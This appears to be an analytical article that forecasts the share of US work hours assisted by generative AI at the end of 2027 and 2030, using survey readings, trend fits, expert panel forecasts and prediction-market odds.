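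Bick and colleagues think experience is part of the reason. Among people who use AI for at least one task, those who were already using it six months earlier use it for about 0.4 more tasks (the average worker performs 4.7). But enthusiasts may both start earlier and use AI for more tasks, so the researchers also took each task a worker performs and checked how common AI use is among other people for that worker's other tasks. Where it was more common, the worker was more likely to use AI for the task in question, even compared with others in similar occupations. If using AI for one task makes it easier to use for the next, use will keep spreading within jobs that already have it, even if AI systems stop improving.

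Measuring use from AI companies' records would not settle which jobs adopt AI most. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have sorted chats into work tasks, but their results all correlate below 0.4 with the survey and with one another. The researchers usually don't know the user's occupation. More than 15% of the OpenAI chats went into a category for editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list that task. A lawyer's request for help with a contract may go into that category and not be counted as legal work.

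## A worked forecast of AI use at work in 2027 and 2030

Firms' plans and exposure scores are mainly about who uses AI, not how much of the working week they use it for. In 2025, LEAP asked its panel to forecast the percentage of US work hours that generative AI would assist at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The median expert answered 4%, 8% and 18%. Enough survey data now exist to compare those answers with simple trends and to build a new forecast.

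### How the question resolves

Murphy and colleagues write that the Forecasting Research Institute will settle the question using a later edition of the survey that Bick and colleagues run with the St. Louis Fed. If there is no later edition, the institute's staff will choose a similar national survey. If a study gives only a range, the institute will use the midpoint. If no study is acceptable, LEAP's panel will estimate the answer.

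The survey runs every quarter, and these rules don't specify which round stands for 31 December or whether a later revision changes the result. The calculations below use the fourth-quarter round and the first figure published for it. Readers can find that figure under RPSGENAIASSISTWRKHRSALL on the *Real-Time Population Survey* page of ALFRED, a St. Louis Fed archive that keeps old versions of each data series.

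Workers report their use in wide bands, so in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming publish the midpoint between the fewest and the most hours the answers allow, counting non-users as zero.

An individual's measured use changes abruptly at the edges of the bands. On an eight-hour day, someone who uses AI for 15 minutes to 1 hour is counted as using it for 8% of the day, and someone who uses it for 1 to 4 hours is counted at 31%. A worker whose use rises from 55 to 65 minutes a day therefore counts about four times as much, while a rise from 1.5 to 3.5 hours has no effect on the measure.

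### The latest reading is lower

| Survey round | Share of work hours assisted |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 4.1% |
| August 2025 | 5.7% |
| May 2026 | 6.3% |
| August 2026 | 5.3% |

The first figure comes from FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* The researchers published the second in the St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025), and AI CERTs reports it. The third comes from Nordqvist's *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (2026). The newest comes from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes results from the same survey.

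The fall from 6.3% to 5.3% is probably too large to be sampling error alone. The survey covers about 3,500 workers a round. If workers' shares of hours have a standard deviation of roughly 14 points, which is a guess, the standard error of one round is 14 / √3,500 = 0.24 points, or perhaps 0.3 after weighting. The standard error of the difference between two rounds is then about 0.4 points, less than half the one-point fall. The share of workers using AI for their job also fell, from 45.2% to 40.5%, which is about four standard errors.

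Use may have fallen, or the August sample may have included fewer enthusiasts. Summer holidays could also have played a part, but the August 2026 figure was lower than the August 2025 one too. Workers' estimates of the time AI saves them rose, however, from 1.75% of work hours in the third quarter of 2025, in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, to 2.1% in August 2026. Since late 2024 the two measures have grown by similar amounts, hours assisted by 29% and time saved by about 31%.

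### Four ways to extend the series

Before the August 2026 figure came out, a forecaster had figures of 4.1% for the fourth quarter of 2024 and 6.3% for the second quarter of 2026, six quarters apart. The end of 2027 is six quarters after the second quarter of 2026, and the end of 2030 is 18 quarters after it.

A straight line adds 2.2 points every six quarters:

- end of 2027: 6.3 + 2.2 = 8.5%
- end of 2030: 6.3 + 3 × 2.2 = 12.9%

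Constant growth multiplies by 6.3 / 4.1 = 1.537 every six quarters:

- end of 2027: 6.3 × 1.537 = 9.7%
- end of 2030: 6.3 × 1.537³ = 22.9%

A logistic curve needs a ceiling *L*. On such a curve, the ratio of the share reached to the share still to come, *y* / (*L* − *y*), grows by a constant factor. With a ceiling of 20%, the ratio went from 4.1 / 15.9 = 0.258 to 6.3 / 13.7 = 0.460, a factor of 1.783. Six quarters later it is 0.820, and

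*y* = 20 × 0.820 / 1.820 = 9.0%.

Multiplying 0.460 by 1.783 three times gives 2.61, which converts to 14.5% at the end of 2030. With a ceiling of 60%, the same steps give 9.5% at the end of 2027 and 19.5% at the end of 2030.

| Method | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Straight line | 8.5% | 12.9% |
| Logistic, ceiling 20% | 9.0% | 14.5% |
| Logistic, ceiling 60% | 9.5% | 19.5% |
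| Constant growth | 9.7% | 22.9% |

The four trend methods give forecasts for 2027 within 1.2 points of each other, so it hardly matters which one a forecaster picks. Their forecasts for 2030 are 10 points apart, and two data points aren't enough to tell which is right.

### Refitting with the new figure

Replacing the May 2026 figure with the August one changes the forecasts more than any choice of curve did. The refit also shows why a forecaster shouldn't draw a trend through two points. The last two columns use all four readings and fit each curve by least squares, which makes the squared misses as small as possible. (For constant growth and the logistic curves, the fit is to the logarithm of the share and of the ratio above.)

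| Method | 2027, from November 2024 and August 2026 | 2030, from the same two | 2027, from all four readings | 2030, from all four readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Straight line | 6.2% | 8.2% | 7.1% | 9.6% |
| Logistic, ceiling 20% | 6.3% | 9.0% | 7.3% | 10.7% |
| Logistic, ceiling 60% | 6.3% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 11.9% |
| Constant growth | 6.4% | 9.9% | 7.5% | 12.6% |

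Moving the end point by one quarter cut the constant-growth forecast for 2030 from 22.9% to 9.9%. Even the 2027 forecasts fell by two to three points. The curves' earlier agreement was not evidence that they were accurate, because they all depended on the same May figure.

The fit to four readings is the best of the three because no single round determines it. Adding the rounds in between would improve it further.

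### More users, or more hours per user?

The share of hours assisted is roughly the share of workers who used AI last week times the share of their hours in which they used it. (This assumes that users and non-users work equally long weeks.) FRED Blog's figures allow the split:

| | Late 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used AI for work last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
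| Share of weekly users' own hours | about 14.5% | about 16% |

The number of weekly users grew 39%, while hours per user grew only about 11%. FRED Blog remarks that existing users now use AI more heavily, but most of the growth came from new users. This split is approximate because the first row's late-2024 figure is from one quarter earlier than the second row's.

If every worker used AI each week, but only for 16% of their hours, the total would be 16%, so new users alone can't produce LEAP's median forecast of 18% for 2030. Reaching it would take something like 60% of workers using AI for 30% of their hours. Workers in computing and mathematical occupations, among the heaviest users, used AI for nearly 12% of their hours in late 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). The median expert expects the average American worker to reach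 about one and a half times that share by 2030.

Hours per user could still rise. Bick and colleagues found that people who have used AI for longer use it for more of their tasks, and most current users are fairly new. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 adults, found that 9% of workers save eight or more hours a week with AI and account for over half of all the hours saved. If many ordinary users start using AI as that 9% do, the total will rise quickly. But because so few people account for so much of the total, the estimate changes a lot when the sample includes a few more or fewer of them.

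The figures for individual occupations are too noisy for a forecaster to do better by forecasting each one and adding up the results, as Baumgärtner and Farmer did with the parts of a wind farm's cost. For life, physical and social scientists, the share of hours rose from 3.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 12.7% two quarters later, then fell to 10.1%.

### LEAP's panel started from the wrong figure

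LEAP told its panel that AI had assisted 2.0% of work hours in September 2024. On the same page, it gave the study's range as 1.3% to 5.4%, which has a midpoint of 3.35%, and called 2.0% the average. Murphy and colleagues explain that the 2.0% came from an earlier version of the paper. A later version changed the range to 1.6% to 6.6%, which has a midpoint of 4.1%.

The median forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 assumed that use would double in 15 months, but revised figures show that it had already reached 4.1% in 2024. The rounds before and after the due date gave 5.7% and 6.3%, so the forecast was almost certainly too low. In AI Digest's survey, an outdated starting figure for revenue caused a similar error.

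The panel's unadjusted forecasts of 8% for the end of 2027 and 18% for 2030 are better than rescaled ones. The panel's starting figure was about half the measured 4.1%, and applying the ninefold growth it expected by 2030 to the measured figure would give 37%. But use has grown much more slowly than the panel expected. A straight line from its 4% at the end of 2025 to its 8% at the end of 2027 passes through about 5.3% in August 2026, which is what the survey found. The underestimated starting figure and the overestimated growth have cancelled out so far, though there is no particular reason for them to keep doing so.

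The public's median for 2030 was 10%, well below the experts'. It is now close to the refitted trends.

### How wide should the range be?

The four readings miss the fitted straight line by a typical 0.78 points (the standard deviation, allowing for the two numbers estimated). For a forecast at quarter *t*, counting from the fourth quarter of 2024, the standard error is

0.78 × √(1 + 1/4 + (*t* − 4)²/30),

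where 4 is the average date of the readings and 30 measures how spread out those dates are. At the end of 2027, *t* is 12 and the standard error is 1.4 points. At the end of 2030, *t* is 24 and it is 3.0 points. Nearly all of the increase comes from the last term, the error in the slope, which is the same thing that dominates Farmer and Lafond's formula at long horizons.

With so few data points, an 80% range must extend about 1.9 standard errors either side of the forecast. That gives roughly 4% to 10% for 2027 and 4% to 15% for 2030, if use follows a straight line. The forecast could also be wrong for several other reasons.

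People estimate from memory how long they used AI. This question asks what the survey will report, not how much AI people really use, so a bias in their estimates matters only if it changes. That could happen if AI becomes so ordinary that people stop noticing it inside other software.

The St. Louis Fed revised its 2024 results because the order of the survey questions changed. The midpoint of its range for work hours rose by about a fifth, from 3.35% to 4.1%, though nobody's behaviour had changed. The Census Bureau's figure moved far more when it introduced a new question. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes most of the gap between worker and firm surveys to measurement, so a replacement survey could give quite a different answer. If the workers Lazer and colleagues surveyed all have 40-hour weeks, their answers imply that AI saves at least 2.4% of work hours,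 already above the 2.1% in the tracker.

Agents can lower measured AI use even as AI does more of the work, because the survey counts only the time a worker spends actively using AI. A programmer who spends two hours a day working through code with a chatbot counts as using AI for 31% of the day. If the programmer instead hands the same work to an agent and spends half an hour giving instructions and checking the result, the figure falls to 8%.

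The effect of agents is probably small so far. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports that 20% of respondents give AI at least one task they used to give a coworker or contractor, but that AI rarely does most or all of a task. By 2030 the effect could be large. Agents could instead raise measured use, if people who supervise them all day report that they used AI all day. The measure can go up to about 75%, because the top band, more than four hours, has a midpoint of six hours on an eight-hour day.

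### Combining the forecasts

The prediction market Manifold copied LEAP's questions. The odds on *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* imply a median just under 10%. The odds for 2030 imply a median of about 24%, with a fifth of the probability on shares above 50%. Few people have traded on these questions, and only for play money. The traders could read LEAP's results on the same page, so their forecasts aren't independent of the experts'.

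| Forecast | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Trend (median of the four curves, all readings) | 7.4% | 11.3% |
| LEAP's experts | 8% | 18% |
| Manifold | 9.8% | 24% |
| Median of all four | 7.7% | 14.7% |
| Median without Manifold | 7.4% | 11.3% |

In the 2022 tournament, medians were much more accurate than most of the individual forecasts behind them. Here there are only four forecasts, and including Manifold changes the result little for 2027 but by more than three percentage points for 2030. A reasonable compromise is 7.5% for the end of 2027 and 13% for the end of 2030.

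The 80% range for 2027 is 5% to 11%. Its upper end is a little higher than the straight line's because a change of wording or a burst of heavy use could add several points. For 2030, a range of 5% to 30% allows for constant growth and for agents raising or lowering the measure. This is still more cautious than the panel, where a quarter of the experts put their median for 2030 above 30% and a tenth put it above 40%, though they answered before the 2026 rounds. Both ranges are based on judgement rather than a formula.

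They imply about a 40% chance that the share reaches LEAP's 8% by the end of 2027, and about a 30% chance that it reaches 18% by the end of 2030. They also imply about a 70% chance of at least 9% in 2030, close to the median expert's 75%. The forecast differs from the panel's mainly on how likely high shares are.

### What would show the forecast wrong

The fourth-quarter round of 2026 is the earliest check. The four-reading trends predict 6.2–6.3% for that round, and the older fit, which ended in May, predicts 7.0–7.3%. A figure of 7% or more would suggest that August was an outlier, and 5% or less would suggest that growth has stopped. Two rounds in a row on the same side would justify changing the 2027 forecast, but one round shouldn't be enough. Cotra raised a forecast of task lengths fourfold after a single noisy measurement and seems to have overshot.

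The forecast gives a one-in-five chance that the share at the end of 2027 will be below 5% or above 11%, and either result would count as a miss. To be worth making, the forecast also has to beat simpler ones. It will be closer than "no change" only if the share is above 6.4%, and closer than LEAP's median only if the share is below 7.75%. For 2030, the corresponding limits are about 9.2% and 15.5%.

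The 2030 figure depends on an assumption that can be checked at the end of 2028. Reaching 13% takes something like 55% of workers using AI each week for 24% of their hours. If weekly users still spend only about 16% of their hours on it by then, 13% will be out of reach without a sudden change, because even 60% of workers using it that much would give less than 10%.

The survey may also change before 2030. If the researchers reword the question about time but still ask some workers the old version, the forecaster should convert the new figure to the old scale and score the forecast against that. If they drop the old version, or start counting the hours that agents work unattended, the forecaster should record the forecast as unscored, whichever way the number moved.
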